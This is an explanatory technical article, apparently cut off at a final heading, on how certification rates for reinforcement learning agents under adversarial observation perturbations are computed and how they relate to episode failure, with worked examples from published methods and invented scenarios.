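# Per-state certification rates of reinforcement learning agents and what they say about episode failure

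## What it means to certify an agent's action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, without being given the right answers. It gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more. Agents have learned to play Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, and engineers have worked on using them to drive cars.

Most modern agents choose their actions with a deep neural network. Someone who alters such a network's input very slightly can often change its output, which for an agent means a different action, possibly a disastrous one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove that, at a given moment in an agent's run, no alteration up to a certain size could change the action. The agent's certification rate is the share of moments for which this proof succeeds.

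### A car beside a wall

Suppose an agent steers a car along a straight road with a wall on its left. The state is the car's true position at a given moment, which consists of the gap between its left side and the wall and the distance it has covered along the road. The agent has no direct access to the state. It receives an observation, which is a position reading from a satellite receiver and may be somewhat off. Based on the observation, the agent picks an action, which is to steer away from the wall, go straight, or steer towards the wall. The policy is the rule that determines the action from the observation.

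Suppose the policy is to steer away when the reading of the gap is below 2 metres, to go straight from 2 to 4 metres, and to steer towards the wall above 4. A crosswind pushes the car 0.2 metres towards the wall at every step. Steering away moves it a metre in the other direction, for a net gain of 0.8. (These numbers, and all later ones about the car, are invented for illustration.)

An episode is one run, here at most ten steps. The car earns a reward of one point for each step it finishes undamaged, and a collision ends the episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, so an episode without a collision has a return of 10. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99.

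The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the car is 1.7 metres from the wall with three steps left in the episode, and a pillar one step ahead juts 1.6 metres out from the wall. If the car goes straight, the wind carries it to 1.5 metres from the wall and it hits the pillar, so the Q-value of going straight is 0. If it steers away, it passes the pillar at 2.5 metres from the wall and collects the remaining three points, so the Q-value of steering away is 3.

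A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates such a value for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The car's policy could come from a DQN whose estimates for "steer away" and "go straight" cross at a reading of 2 metres.

### Disturbing the observation and nothing else

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which established the framework for this subject, also opens with the example of a car that plans its route by satellite positioning. The car crashes into a wall because its policy doesn't account for error in the position reading.

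The environment is in a true state s. An adversary replaces the agent's observation of s with some other state ν(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment moves on from s, under the same dynamics and with the same rewards as before. The adversary may not choose just any ν(s). For each state there is a set B(s) of permitted readings, and ν(s) must lie in it. In the experiments B(s) is a ball around the true state,

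B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε },

which means that the adversary may shift every coordinate of the observation, each by at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. For the car, a budget of 0.4 metres lets the reading of the gap be wrong by up to 0.4 metres in either direction. For an Atari game the coordinates are pixels, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 1/255. That is tiny, and it was still enough to wreck an ordinary DQN: their agent had a return of 21 in every game of Pong when they left it alone, which is the best possible score, and −21, the worst, when they attacked it.

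The adversary in this model represents the worst case, which could be an attacker who intercepts the sensor signal or the most harmful measurement error the sensor could produce. Zhang and colleagues also assume that ν depends only on the current state and stays the same over time. Other researchers study different disturbances, such as changes to the agent's actions or to the physics of the environment (a heavier car, for example). A proof about disturbed readings does not carry over to those cases.

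A toy environment from the same paper shows most clearly how much damage a false reading can do. It has three states and two actions, and B(s) contains all three states, so the adversary can pass off any state as any other. With γ = 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 from every starting state. Under attack, all of these values fall to 0, because the adversary can always report a state in which the policy would choose the wrong action. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the reading.

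### The certified state and the rate

Let a\* be the action that the agent takes in state s when the reading is correct. The state is certified at budget ε if there is a proof that the agent takes a\* for every reading ŝ in B(s). For a DQN, this means that the estimate for a\* remains the highest throughout B(s). The procedure that attempts the proof is called the verifier. Verifiers for neural networks can fail to find a proof even when no reading in B(s) would change the action, so an uncertified state is not necessarily one where an attack works.

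Now let the agent play and record the N states that it visits. The certification rate, which papers call the action certification rate or ACR, is

ACR(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ the verifier proves that the action is constant on B(sᵢ) ],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. It is an ordinary average of ones and zeros over visited states.

For the car, everything can be done by hand. The action changes only where the reading crosses 2 or 4 metres, so the largest error that a state can tolerate, its certified radius, is the distance from the true gap to the nearer of those two thresholds. Start the car 3.1 metres from the wall and let it drive ten steps with correct readings:

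| Step | True gap (m) | Action | Certified radius (m) | Certified at ε = 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | straight | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | 2.9 | straight | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | 2.7 | straight | 0.7 | yes |
| 4 | 2.5 | straight | 0.5 | yes |
| 5 | 2.3 | straight | 0.3 | no |
| 6 | 2.1 | straight | 0.1 | no |
| 7 | 1.9 | steer away | 0.1 | no |
| 8 | 2.7 | straight | 0.7 | yes |
| 9 | 2.5 | straight | 0.5 | yes |
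| 10 | 2.3 | straight | 0.3 | no |

Six of the ten states are certified at a budget of 0.4 metres, so ACR(0.4) = 0.6. At 0.2 metres the rate is 0.8, and at 0.8 metres it is 0.2. A rate is meaningless without its budget, and so is a comparison of rates at different budgets. The rate also depends on the verifier. If the verifier could certify a state only when the true radius was at least twice the budget, the rate at 0.2 metres would drop from 0.8 to 0.6, although the car would be just as safe.

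This definition only suits agents with a finite list of actions. If the car could turn its wheel to any angle, almost any change in the reading would change the angle a little, so no state would be certified. For such agents, Zhang and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on how far the action can move, which does not give a certification rate.

Certification concerns whether the action stays the same when the reading is perturbed, not whether the action is good. In the three-state environment above, a policy that always takes the first action ignores the reading, so every state is certified and the rate is 1. Its value is 100 from two of the starting states but 0 from the third, even with no adversary, because the first action there leaves the agent stuck in a state that gives no reward.

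### Where the measure came from

The measure grew out of work on image classifiers and at first took a slightly different form. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Mirman and Vechev (2019) trained a "student" network alongside the Q-network to copy its choices of action. Because the student maps observations to actions as a classifier maps images to labels, they could train it with existing methods for provably robust classifiers. They then used binary search to find the largest region around each visited state within which they could prove that the student would pick the same action, and reported the average size over 15 games.

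Zhang and colleagues trained the Q-network directly, without a student, and added a penalty whenever some reading in B(s) could bring another action's estimate close to or above that of the chosen action. They also replaced the average size with the share of actions that are provably unchanged at one fixed budget, which is the action certification rate used in later work. Over 50 episodes per game at ε = 1/255, their best agents had rates of 1.000 in Pong and Freeway, 0.984 in BankHeist and 0.475 in RoadRunner.

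The two measures have a simple relation, which follows from the definitions. A state with certified radius r counts as 1 in the rate for every budget up to r, and as 0 for every budget beyond it. Adding up the rate over all budgets therefore gives back the average radius:

average certified radius = ∫₀^∞ ACR(ε) dε.

For the car, the average of the table's fourth column is 0.5 metres, which is also the area under the curve of the rate. But the average doesn't show how the radii are spread. If every state had a radius of 0.5 metres, the rate at 0.4 would be 1. If half the states had a radius of 1 metre and the other half 0, the average would still be 0.5, but the rate at 0.4 would be 0.5. The rate at a fixed budget distinguishes these two cars, but it counts a state that fails by a millimetre the same as one that fails by a metre.

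### Test images and visited states

The certification rate closely resembles certified accuracy, which researchers on image classification have long reported. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label for every disturbed version of the image within the budget. (Many papers report its complement, verified test error.) The two measures differ in that an image has a correct label, whereas an agent's action can only be compared with the action the agent would take without the disturbance.

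Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 0.9 on 10,000 test images. Even if an attacker perturbs every image within the certified limit, the classifier will still label at least 9,000 correctly. What happens on one image doesn't change any of the others, so the average over the test set bounds how often the classifier can fail under attack.

An agent's states are different, because each action helps to decide which state comes next. Suppose the car, with its rate of 0.6 at a budget of 0.4 metres, is level with the pillar at the start of step 9. In the episode in the table, the gap there is 2.5 metres, and the car passes the pillar with 0.9 metres to spare. But if an adversary reports a gap of 2.2 metres at step 7, when the true gap is 1.9, the agent goes straight instead of steering away, and the wind takes the car to 1.7 metres. At step 8 the adversary reports 2.1, and the agent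 goes straight again. This leaves the car 1.5 metres from the wall, and it hits the pillar. Its return is 7 instead of 10.

The adversary changed two actions. One was at a state in the table. The other was at a gap of 1.7 metres, which never occurred in the undisturbed episode, so nobody had run the verifier there and the 0.6 average did not include that state. Unlike a wrong label on an image, a wrong action affects what happens next, and it can lead the agent to states that the average did not cover.

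Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) make a related criticism in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They write that earlier work on provable robustness in reinforcement learning tried to certify the agent at each time step with methods made for the static setting, against an adversary that does not adapt. A real adversary can watch the states and actions so far and adjust its next move.

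When every action in a test episode is certified, as in Pong, the episode's return is guaranteed too. For most tasks, though, Zhang and colleagues thought it impossible to obtain a "certified reward" comparable to certified test error, because the environments are too complex.

Others have since tried to certify the return itself by adding random noise to what the agent observes. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), the return that these methods can certify falls rapidly to zero as the permitted disturbance grows, and even for a small disturbance it is well below the agent's usual return.

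The per-state rate is much easier to obtain, but it describes an agent's actions rather than its episodes. Because it is a number between 0 and 1, like certified accuracy, a rate of 0.98 can be misread as meaning that the agent will fail in about 2 per cent of episodes. A few wrong actions can be enough to make an episode fail, as the car's did after two wrong actions out of eight. The important question is whether a high certification rate means that episodes rarely end in failure when someone is disturbing the agent's observations.

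## How a single state is tested

How useful the certification rate is as evidence about failure depends first on the test the verifier runs at each state. Some tests bound the output of the unmodified network. Others average the network's output over random noise, or restrict the network's design so that its output can only change slowly as its input changes.

### Bounding the difference between two actions

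An adversary can change a DQN agent's action a\* in state s only with a reading ŝ in the ball B(s) that gives some other action a higher estimate than a\*. To rule this out, the verifier has to show that, for every other action a, the largest value of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) over the ball is zero or less. If the largest value is exactly zero, the two actions tie at some reading, and the agent needs a rule that settles ties in favour of a\*.

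Finding the largest value exactly is hard. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each sum. The most common activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Weighted sums are easy to maximise over a ball, but the activations give the whole function many separate peaks, so reaching one peak does not guarantee that there isn't a higher one elsewhere.

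Zhang and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound u(s, a) on the true maximum, and certify the state if u(s, a) ≤ 0 for every action a other than a\*. A certificate is always correct because the true maximum cannot exceed the bound. However, the bound may be so high that the verifier fails to certify a state whose true maxima are all ≤ 0.

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the ways to get such a bound, about twice as much as running the network. The verifier gives each pixel the interval from x − ε to x + ε, computes the smallest and largest value that each weighted sum in the first layer can take, and applies the activation to both. It does the same for each later layer, using the intervals from the layer before, until it has an interval for each action's estimate. Suppose it gives [1.6, 2.3] for a\* and [0.9, 1.7] for another action a. The intervals overlap between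 1.6 and 1.7, so the verifier can't certify the state.

The overlap may not correspond to any real reading, though. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the disturbances of two coordinates, in units of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and let the two estimates be (with invented numbers)

Q(ŝ, a\*) = 1.95 + 0.10 δ₁ + 0.25 δ₂

Q(ŝ, a) = 1.30 + 0.10 δ₁ − 0.30 δ₂.

These have exactly the two intervals above. The estimate for a\* sinks to 1.6 only if δ₁ = −1, and the estimate for a climbs to 1.7 only if δ₁ = +1. No reading does both. If the verifier subtracts before it takes the maximum, δ₁ cancels, and

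Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) = −0.65 − 0.55 δ₂,

which is at most −0.1. The bound on the difference certifies a state that the separate intervals could not.

To subtract first in a real network, the verifier has to track how each number depends on the pixels, which the activations make difficult. Convex relaxation replaces each activation with a looser constraint. If the input z of a ReLU can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, its true output follows a line with a kink at 0. The relaxation permits every output in the triangle between that kinked line and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Any local maximum of the relaxed problem is also its global maximum, so the verifier can solve it efficiently. Because the relaxed problem still contains every true output, its maximum is at least the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of intervals and relaxation that takes a few times as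 long as running the network.

The slack has a price, which a second invented example shows. Take a single disturbance δ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, δ) and h₂ = max(0, δ − 0.5), and suppose that

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) = −0.6 + h₁ − 2h₂.

As δ grows, h₁ − 2h₂ rises to 0.5 at δ = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. The difference between the action scores therefore never exceeds −0.1, and no disturbance changes the action. But the relaxation lets h₁ go up to (δ + 1)/2, which is 0.75 instead of 0.5 at δ = 0.5. This raises the bound on the difference to 0.15, and the test fails because the bound is positive. Plain intervals give a looser bound of 0.4 because they combine the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂.

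Splitting the range of δ at 0 lets the verifier certify the state. On the left half, both units are 0 and the difference is −0.6. On the right half, h₁ equals δ exactly, so it needs no relaxation, and the relaxed bound on the difference is −0.1. Both halves pass. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every piece, so with unlimited time it would leave no state undecided. However, the number of pieces can double with each split, and an Atari network has thousands of units.

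### Averaging over noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, took a different route, which others had developed for image classifiers under the name of randomized smoothing. They leave the network alone and change how the agent uses it. At each step the agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation many times over, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the action with the highest average estimate:

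Q̃(s, a) = average of Q(s + Δ, a) over Δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

A small shift in the observation can change Q sharply but not Q̃, because the noisy copies of two nearby observations have almost the same distribution.

The average can change only so fast as the observation moves. Let V_min and V_max be the lowest and highest estimates the network can give, and rescale the average to a number between 0 and 1, q = (Q̃ − V_min)/(V_max − V_min). The average changes fastest when the network's estimate is V_max on one side of a flat boundary and V_min on the other. If the observation lies a distance t inside the high side, a share Φ(t/σ) of its noisy copies falls on that side, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Then q = Φ(t/σ), so σΦ⁻¹(q) = t. For any other network, σΦ⁻¹(q) changes by at most the distance the observation moves, a result that Wu and colleagues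 take from the work on classifiers.

The certificate follows in two lines. Let q₁ and q₂ belong to the best action and the runner-up. A disturbance of length d lowers σΦ⁻¹(q₁) by at most d and raises σΦ⁻¹(q₂) by at most d, so the runner-up can overtake only if 2d is at least the gap between them. Every disturbance shorter than

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

leaves the action as it is. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the two inverse values are 0.524 and 0.253, and r = 0.05 × 0.271, or about 0.0136. On a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, that covers a change of three of the 255 brightness steps in a single pixel, or a far smaller change in many pixels at once.

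For fixed q₁ and q₂, the radius r grows with σ, but heavier noise also blurs the difference between the actions. If doubling σ to 0.2 brought q₁ and q₂ to 0.66 and 0.62, the radius would fall to 0.0107. Wu and colleagues describe this trade-off and report that the best σ depends on the game and the training method.

The certified radius applies only to the smoothed policy, which acts on the averages, and not to an agent that runs the network once on the plain observation. Getting the guarantee therefore requires deploying the smoothed agent. In the experiments, it used 10,000 noisy copies per step, which took between 2 and 9 seconds on a graphics card. The smoothed agent may also play worse. In Freeway, an ordinary DQN's score fell rapidly as the noise grew.

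The guarantee also holds only with a certain confidence, because nobody can compute the average exactly. Wu and colleagues estimate it from m = 10,000 samples, subtract an allowance from the best action's average and add the same allowance to the runner-up's. The allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. As a share of the range V_max − V_min it is

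√( ln(1/α) / 2m ),

where α is the permitted chance of error for each bound. They set α = 0.05, which gives 0.0122. The example's q₁ and q₂ become 0.688 and 0.612, and the radius shrinks from 0.0136 to 0.0102. If the sampled averages lie less than 0.0245 apart, the state gets no certificate at all.

An α of 0.05 is high for a single state and far too high for an episode, where hundreds of certificates must all be correct. Lowering α only slowly increases the allowance, which grows with the square root of a logarithm. At an α of 0.00005, a thousand times smaller, the allowance would be 0.022.

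A classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1, but a Q-network's output has no fixed limits. Wu and colleagues estimate V_min and V_max from the network's values along sampled trajectories, and clip every output to that range before averaging. A poor estimate of the range doesn't invalidate the certificate, which applies to the clipped and smoothed policy whatever the range is. But a range that is too wide or too narrow can do harm. Suppose the averages are 7 and 6 on a range from 0 to 10, which gives the 0.7 and 0.6 of the example. On a range from −5 to 15, the same averages become 0.6 and 0.55, and the radius drops to 0.0064. If the range stopped at 5.5, clipping would reduce both estimates to the same number, and the agent could no longer rank the two actions.

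The test here measures a disturbance by its Euclidean length, whereas Zhang and colleagues limit the change to each pixel separately. A disturbance that changes each of N numbers by ε has Euclidean length ε√N. A full Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels in three colours, so √N is about 317, and the Euclidean radius must be about 1.25 to cover every disturbance of up to 1/255 per pixel. For the grey 84 × 84 pictures that DQN agents commonly read, the radius must be about 0.33. The example's radius of 0.0136 is much smaller than either.

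### Building a network that changes slowly

Smoothing makes an existing agent less sensitive by averaging. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a network designed to be insensitive from the start. Its agent, SortRL, gives each action a score that can change by no more than the largest change in any coordinate of the observation. This means each score is a 1-Lipschitz function of the observation in the maximum norm.

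If each of the network's scores changes by at most ε whenever no input coordinate moves by more than ε, a state can be tested with one subtraction. The best score falls by at most ε and the runner-up rises by at most ε, so the action stays the same if the margin between them is at least 2ε. Half the margin is therefore a certified radius. For example, scores of 0.031 and 0.020 have a margin of 0.011 and a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. The verifier certifies this state at a budget of 1/255 but not at 2/255. The test needs no samples and no second pass through the network.

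The property comes from how each unit works. A unit adds a learned number to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and forms a weighted sum with fixed weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, where ρ is at least 0 and below 1. Suppose two sets of inputs differ by at most d in every place. Adding the same numbers to both doesn't change the differences, and taking absolute values can't widen them. After sorting, the k-th largest entries of the two lists still differ by at most d. The weights add up to at most 1, so the outputs also differ by at most d, and the same bound holds for a stack of layers. An ordinary network has no such limit, because training can make its weights arbitrarily large.

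The design complicates training because its units never output negative values, so an offset builds up from layer to layer. The usual fix is to subtract each layer's average, but that average shifts during training as the agent's observations change. Nie and colleagues avoid this by first training an ordinary agent without disturbance, recording the states it visits and the actions it takes, and then training the SortRL network as a student to copy those actions. An extra term in the training loss widens the margin wherever the student picks the same action as the original agent and the margin is below a set threshold. Fischer, Mirman and Vechev had also used a student network to get certificates, but theirs had an ordinary design.

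The three tests compare as follows.

| Test | Policy that gets the certificate | Limit on the disturbance | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation (Zhang and colleagues) | The trained network itself | Each coordinate, at most ε | Certain |
| Smoothing (Wu and colleagues) | The average over noisy copies | Euclidean length, at most r | Holds at a chosen confidence |
| Lipschitz design (Nie and colleagues) | The trained network itself, which must have the special design | Each coordinate, at most ε | Certain |

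### A rate of zero and a perfect score

None of these tests can prove that a state is vulnerable. A failed test shows only that its bound was not strong enough to certify the state, which can happen for reasons that have little to do with the agent's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues trained two agents to play Pong. Both are SA-DQNs, their name for DQNs trained with the robustness penalty. The penalty depends on the reading in the ball that most favours some other action over a\*. One agent was trained by searching for that reading with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the true observation and, for a fixed number of steps, nudges every pixel in the direction that most favours the other actions. The other was trained with an upper bound on the penalty, computed by convex relaxation.

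Both agents won every game 21 to 0, with and without a ten-step PGD attack that changed every observation by up to 1/255. At that budget, the certification rate was 0.0 for the agent trained with PGD and 1.000 for the agent trained with convex relaxation. The ordinary DQN also had a rate of 0.0 but lost every game under attack, so a rate of zero occurred with both the best and the worst possible result.

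Much of the gap between 0.0 and 1.000 comes from training. Training with convex relaxation lowered the upper bound u(s, a) over millions of frames, and the verifier compares that same bound with zero. PGD training lowers the difference only at the readings that the search finds, and does not directly reduce the slack in the relaxation. In a network with several layers, the slack from one layer passes into the next, where the weights may multiply it.

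The failed attack doesn't prove that the PGD-trained agent's actions can't be changed, since a stronger attack might succeed. A score of 21 shows only that the attack did no damage. In Pong the ball spends much of its time far from the agent's paddle, when a wrong move may do no harm. In any of this agent's uncertified states, it could be that no disturbance changes the action, that one changes it without doing harm, or that one changes it but the attack missed it. Zhang and colleagues report the returns and the rates side by side, but these two numbers aren't enough to distinguish the three cases.

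Smoothing gives some further evidence that the verifier is partly responsible for low certification rates. In Freeway, too, the PGD-trained version had a rate of 0.0. Wu and colleagues smoothed the agent that Zhang and colleagues had released for this game, with noise of up to σ = 4.0, and obtained certified radii above 2.0. By the conversion above, such a radius is more than enough to cover every disturbance of 1/255 per pixel. The smoothed agent is a different policy, so this doesn't show that the original's actions were safe. Another reason for caution is that the agent kept its score under noise with a standard deviation four times the whole range of brightness. A policy that can do so probably makes little use of the picture, and a policy that ignores its observations is easy to certify, as the three-state environment showed.

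### Splitting the uncertified states

An attack can settle some of the states that the verifier leaves open. If PGD or any other search finds a reading within the budget at which the agent takes a different action, that reading is itself the proof that the state is vulnerable. Every visited state then falls into one of three groups: certified, broken (an attack has changed the action) and undecided. The share of states at which the action really can't change lies between two measurable numbers:

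certification rate ≤ true share ≤ 1 − share of broken states.

A verifier and an attack together bound the true share of certifiable states, as the car example shows. At a budget of 0.2 metres, the true share is 0.8, since only steps 6 and 7 have a radius below 0.2. The loose verifier from earlier, which needs a radius of twice the budget, certifies six of the ten states and leaves out steps 5, 6, 7 and 10. An attack then tries two false readings at each of those four, one 0.2 metres too high and one 0.2 metres too low. At step 6 the true gap is 2.1 metres, and a reading of 1.9 makes the car steer away when it should go straight. At step 7 the true gap is 1.9 metres, and a reading of 2.1 makes the car go straight when it should steer away. At steps 5 and 10 the gap is 2.3 metres, and neither reading changes the action. The attack therefore breaks two states and leaves two undecided, which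 places the true share between 0.6 and 0.8.

A weaker attack that tries only readings that are too high would succeed at step 7 but fail at step 6, and the interval would then run from 0.6 to 0.9. The upper end therefore depends on the strength of the attack, just as the lower end depends on the tightness of the verifier. A wide interval means that either the attack or the verifier needs improvement.

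The attack is also a useful check on the verifier. If it changes the action at a state that a convex relaxation has certified, there is a bug in the code for either the attack or the verifier. With smoothing, an occasional successful attack on a certified state could instead be one of the errors allowed by the error rate α.

For an agent like the PGD-trained SA-DQN, which has a certification rate of 0.0, the lower bound on the share of robust states is 0, and the upper bound depends on how often an attack changes the action. If the attack changed the action in 90 per cent of states, at most 10 per cent could be robust, whereas if it changed the action in none, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

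### When the action is a number

When an agent sets a continuous quantity, such as the force of a robot's motor, there is no exact invariance to prove, and the certificate is Zhang and colleagues' bound on the size of the change,

U(s) ≥ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖,

where π(s) is the action that the agent takes on reading s. They compute U(s) with the same convex relaxation as before.

For agents trained with DDPG, which output one definite action, the reported measure is the distance between the upper and lower bounds on each component of the action, averaged over the components. Each component runs from −1 to 1, so a range of 2 means that the certificate excludes nothing. The ordinary agents usually came close to 2, whereas agents trained with the robustness penalty had much tighter bounds. The average can hide a component that the certificate leaves unrestricted. If a robot has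 eight motors and the bounds fix seven of them exactly but allow the eighth any value from −1 to 1, the average range is only 0.25.

Agents trained with PPO, another common method, draw their action at random from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the reading. For these agents, Zhang and colleagues bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution with the disturbance differs from the one without it. If the disturbance only moves the centre, the divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.02 when it is 0.5, because the shift is then small compared with the agent's own randomness. They could tighten these certificates with a heavier penalty in training, but this would reduce performance.

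To turn either bound into a rate, somebody has to choose a tolerance τ and count the states where the change stays within it:

ACR(ε, τ) = share of visited states with U(s) ≤ τ.

This definition naturally extends the one for discrete actions, but its result can depend heavily on the tolerance τ. Suppose the car turns its wheel by 10 degrees for every metre by which the reading falls short of 3 metres. With a budget of 0.4 metres, the angle can be wrong by up to 4 degrees in every state. The rate is then 1 at a tolerance of 5 degrees and 0 at a tolerance of 3 degrees. No tolerance is obviously right, since an error of 4 degrees may be harmless on an open road but cause a crash beside a pillar.

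### The rate as a curve

Even with discrete actions, the rate has one free choice in it, the budget. A verifier that returns a radius for each state gives the rate at every budget at once. Wu and colleagues report it in this form and call it the certified ratio. For an episode of H steps with radii r₁ to r_H, it is

η(r) = (1/H) · Σₜ 1[ rₜ ≥ r ],

the share of steps whose certified radius is at least r. This is the same quantity as ACR(r), applied to the smoothed policy and with Euclidean length as the measure of disturbance. They averaged it over ten episodes of 500 steps each. In Freeway the radii were larger overall than in Pong, and large radii were also more frequent.

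The curve starts at the share of states with any certificate and never rises. For the car, an exact verifier and the loose one give the following curves.

| Budget (m) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Loose verifier | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loose verifier's curve has the same shape as the exact verifier's but half the width. The two agree at the smallest budget. At middle budgets they differ as much as the curves of two agents with very different robustness might, even though both are for the same car.

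Smoothing limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the agent is. In the most favourable state possible, the sampled q₁ is 1 and the sampled q₂ is 0. After the allowance of 0.0122 on each side, the formula gives a radius of 2.25σ, so with 10,000 samples and α = 0.05 every curve must drop to zero by that radius. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found values of σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suitable for almost all the training methods they compared. The largest certifiable radius at those settings is therefore between 0.023 and 0.068, but covering a disturbance of 1/255 per pixel takes a radius of at least 0.33. With these values of σ, smoothing would give every Pong agent a rate of 0 at that budget, including the one for which convex relaxation gives 1.000.

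## Which states enter the average

A verifier tests one state at a time, so a certification rate depends on which states researchers choose to test. Two researchers could run the same verifier on the same agent and get different rates because they started the agent from different positions or averaged the results differently.

### The usual protocol

Researchers usually freeze the trained network, let the agent play without any disturbance, and run the verifier on every observation the agent receives. Nie and colleagues describe this procedure and define the rate as the number of certified states divided by N, the number of states collected, but they don't give the value of N.

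Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether their 50 episodes per game were clean, or whether long episodes count more in the average than short ones.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same measure in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* to evaluate RADIAL, their method for training robust agents. They report each return as the mean of 20 runs with a standard error, but give only a single number for each rate.

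The agents choose one action for every four frames of the game, so the rate counts decisions rather than frames. Agents that sample actions from their policy during training take the most probable action during evaluation, so the tested states come from more predictable play than the agents showed in training.

The missing details matter because published rates for the same method disagree. For the SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 0.475 in RoadRunner, and Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.602, apparently for the same released agent at the same budget of 1/255. In BankHeist the two figures are 0.984 and 0.976. The gap in RoadRunner could come from a different verifier or a different sample of states.

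### An average over the places the agent goes

Let c(s) be 1 if the verifier certifies state s and 0 if it doesn't. As the number of clean episodes grows, the rate approaches

ACR(ε) = Σₛ d(s) · c(s),

d(s) = (expected visits to s per episode) / (expected steps per episode).

Here d is the clean policy's state distribution. The policy affects the rate through c, because it determines how wide the margins are, and through d, because it determines which states the agent visits.

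Suppose a robot has to cross a narrow ledge to reach its goal. (The examples in this section are invented.) The direct route takes 20 steps, 4 of them on the ledge, and the verifier certifies every state except those 4, so the certification rate is 16/20 = 0.80. A second robot takes a 40-step detour that includes the same 4 steps on the ledge, so its rate is 36/40 = 0.90. The second robot looks more robust, but an adversary gets four chances to change an action on the ledge with both robots.

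If the second robot also stood still for 160 steps in a safe place, its rate would climb to 0.98.

To see where such a difference comes from, divide the states into regions. Let w(k) be the share of steps that a robot spends in region k, and let c(k) be the share of those steps that the verifier certifies. For two robots A and B,

ACR_A − ACR_B = Σₖ w_A(k) · (c_A(k) − c_B(k)) + Σₖ (w_A(k) − w_B(k)) · c_B(k).

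The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from how robust the robots are in the same places, and the second is the part that comes from where they spend their time. For the two routes, the first sum is 0 and the second is (0.2 − 0.1) × 0 + (0.8 − 0.9) × 1 = −0.1, so the whole gap comes from the difference in time spent away from the ledge.

The number of uncertified states per episode doesn't have this problem. It is easy to compute if a paper gives the average episode length:

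uncertified states per episode = (1 − ACR) × average length.

The result is 4 for both robots. Even a very high certification rate is hard to interpret without the episode length. One of the RADIAL agents has a rate of 0.998 in Freeway, which would mean one uncertified state per episode if an episode lasted 500 decisions and four if it lasted 2,000.

### Long episodes count for more

When episodes differ in length, the average can depend on whether we pool all the states, as in Nie and colleagues' formula, or compute a rate for each episode and average those. If the robot takes the direct route half the time and the detour half the time, pooling gives 52/60 = 0.867, and averaging by episode gives 0.85.

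Let Tᵢ be the length of episode i and rᵢ its own rate. Then

pooled rate = average of rᵢ + Cov(Tᵢ, rᵢ) / average of Tᵢ.

The pooled rate and the average by episode agree if episode length and certification rate are unrelated. The pooled rate is higher if longer episodes tend to have higher rates, as one would expect where failure ends the episode. Suppose a robot completes nine detours of 40 steps, each with a rate of 0.9, and in a tenth episode falls after 5 steps, of which the verifier certified only one. The pooled rate is 325/365 = 0.89, and the average by episode is 0.83. The episode with the fall is 10 per cent of the episodes but only 1.4 per cent of the states, so it barely changes the pooled rate.

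Both averages are valid. The pooled rate describes a typical decision, and the average by episode describes a typical episode. The average by episode is more relevant to episode failure, but it still treats a 5-step episode with one uncertified state the same as a 500-step episode with a hundred, since 80% of the states are certified in both.

If all episodes have the same length, like Wu and colleagues' 500-step episodes, the two methods give the same average. However, a fixed length excludes every state after the cut-off.

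Nie and colleagues use a different, discounted weighting in their proof that links changes in the action to lost return. A state t steps into the episode has a weight proportional to γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99, a state at step 100 counts about a third as much as the first one. The certification rate weights every step equally, although less return usually remains to be lost near the end of an episode.

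### How training moves the distribution

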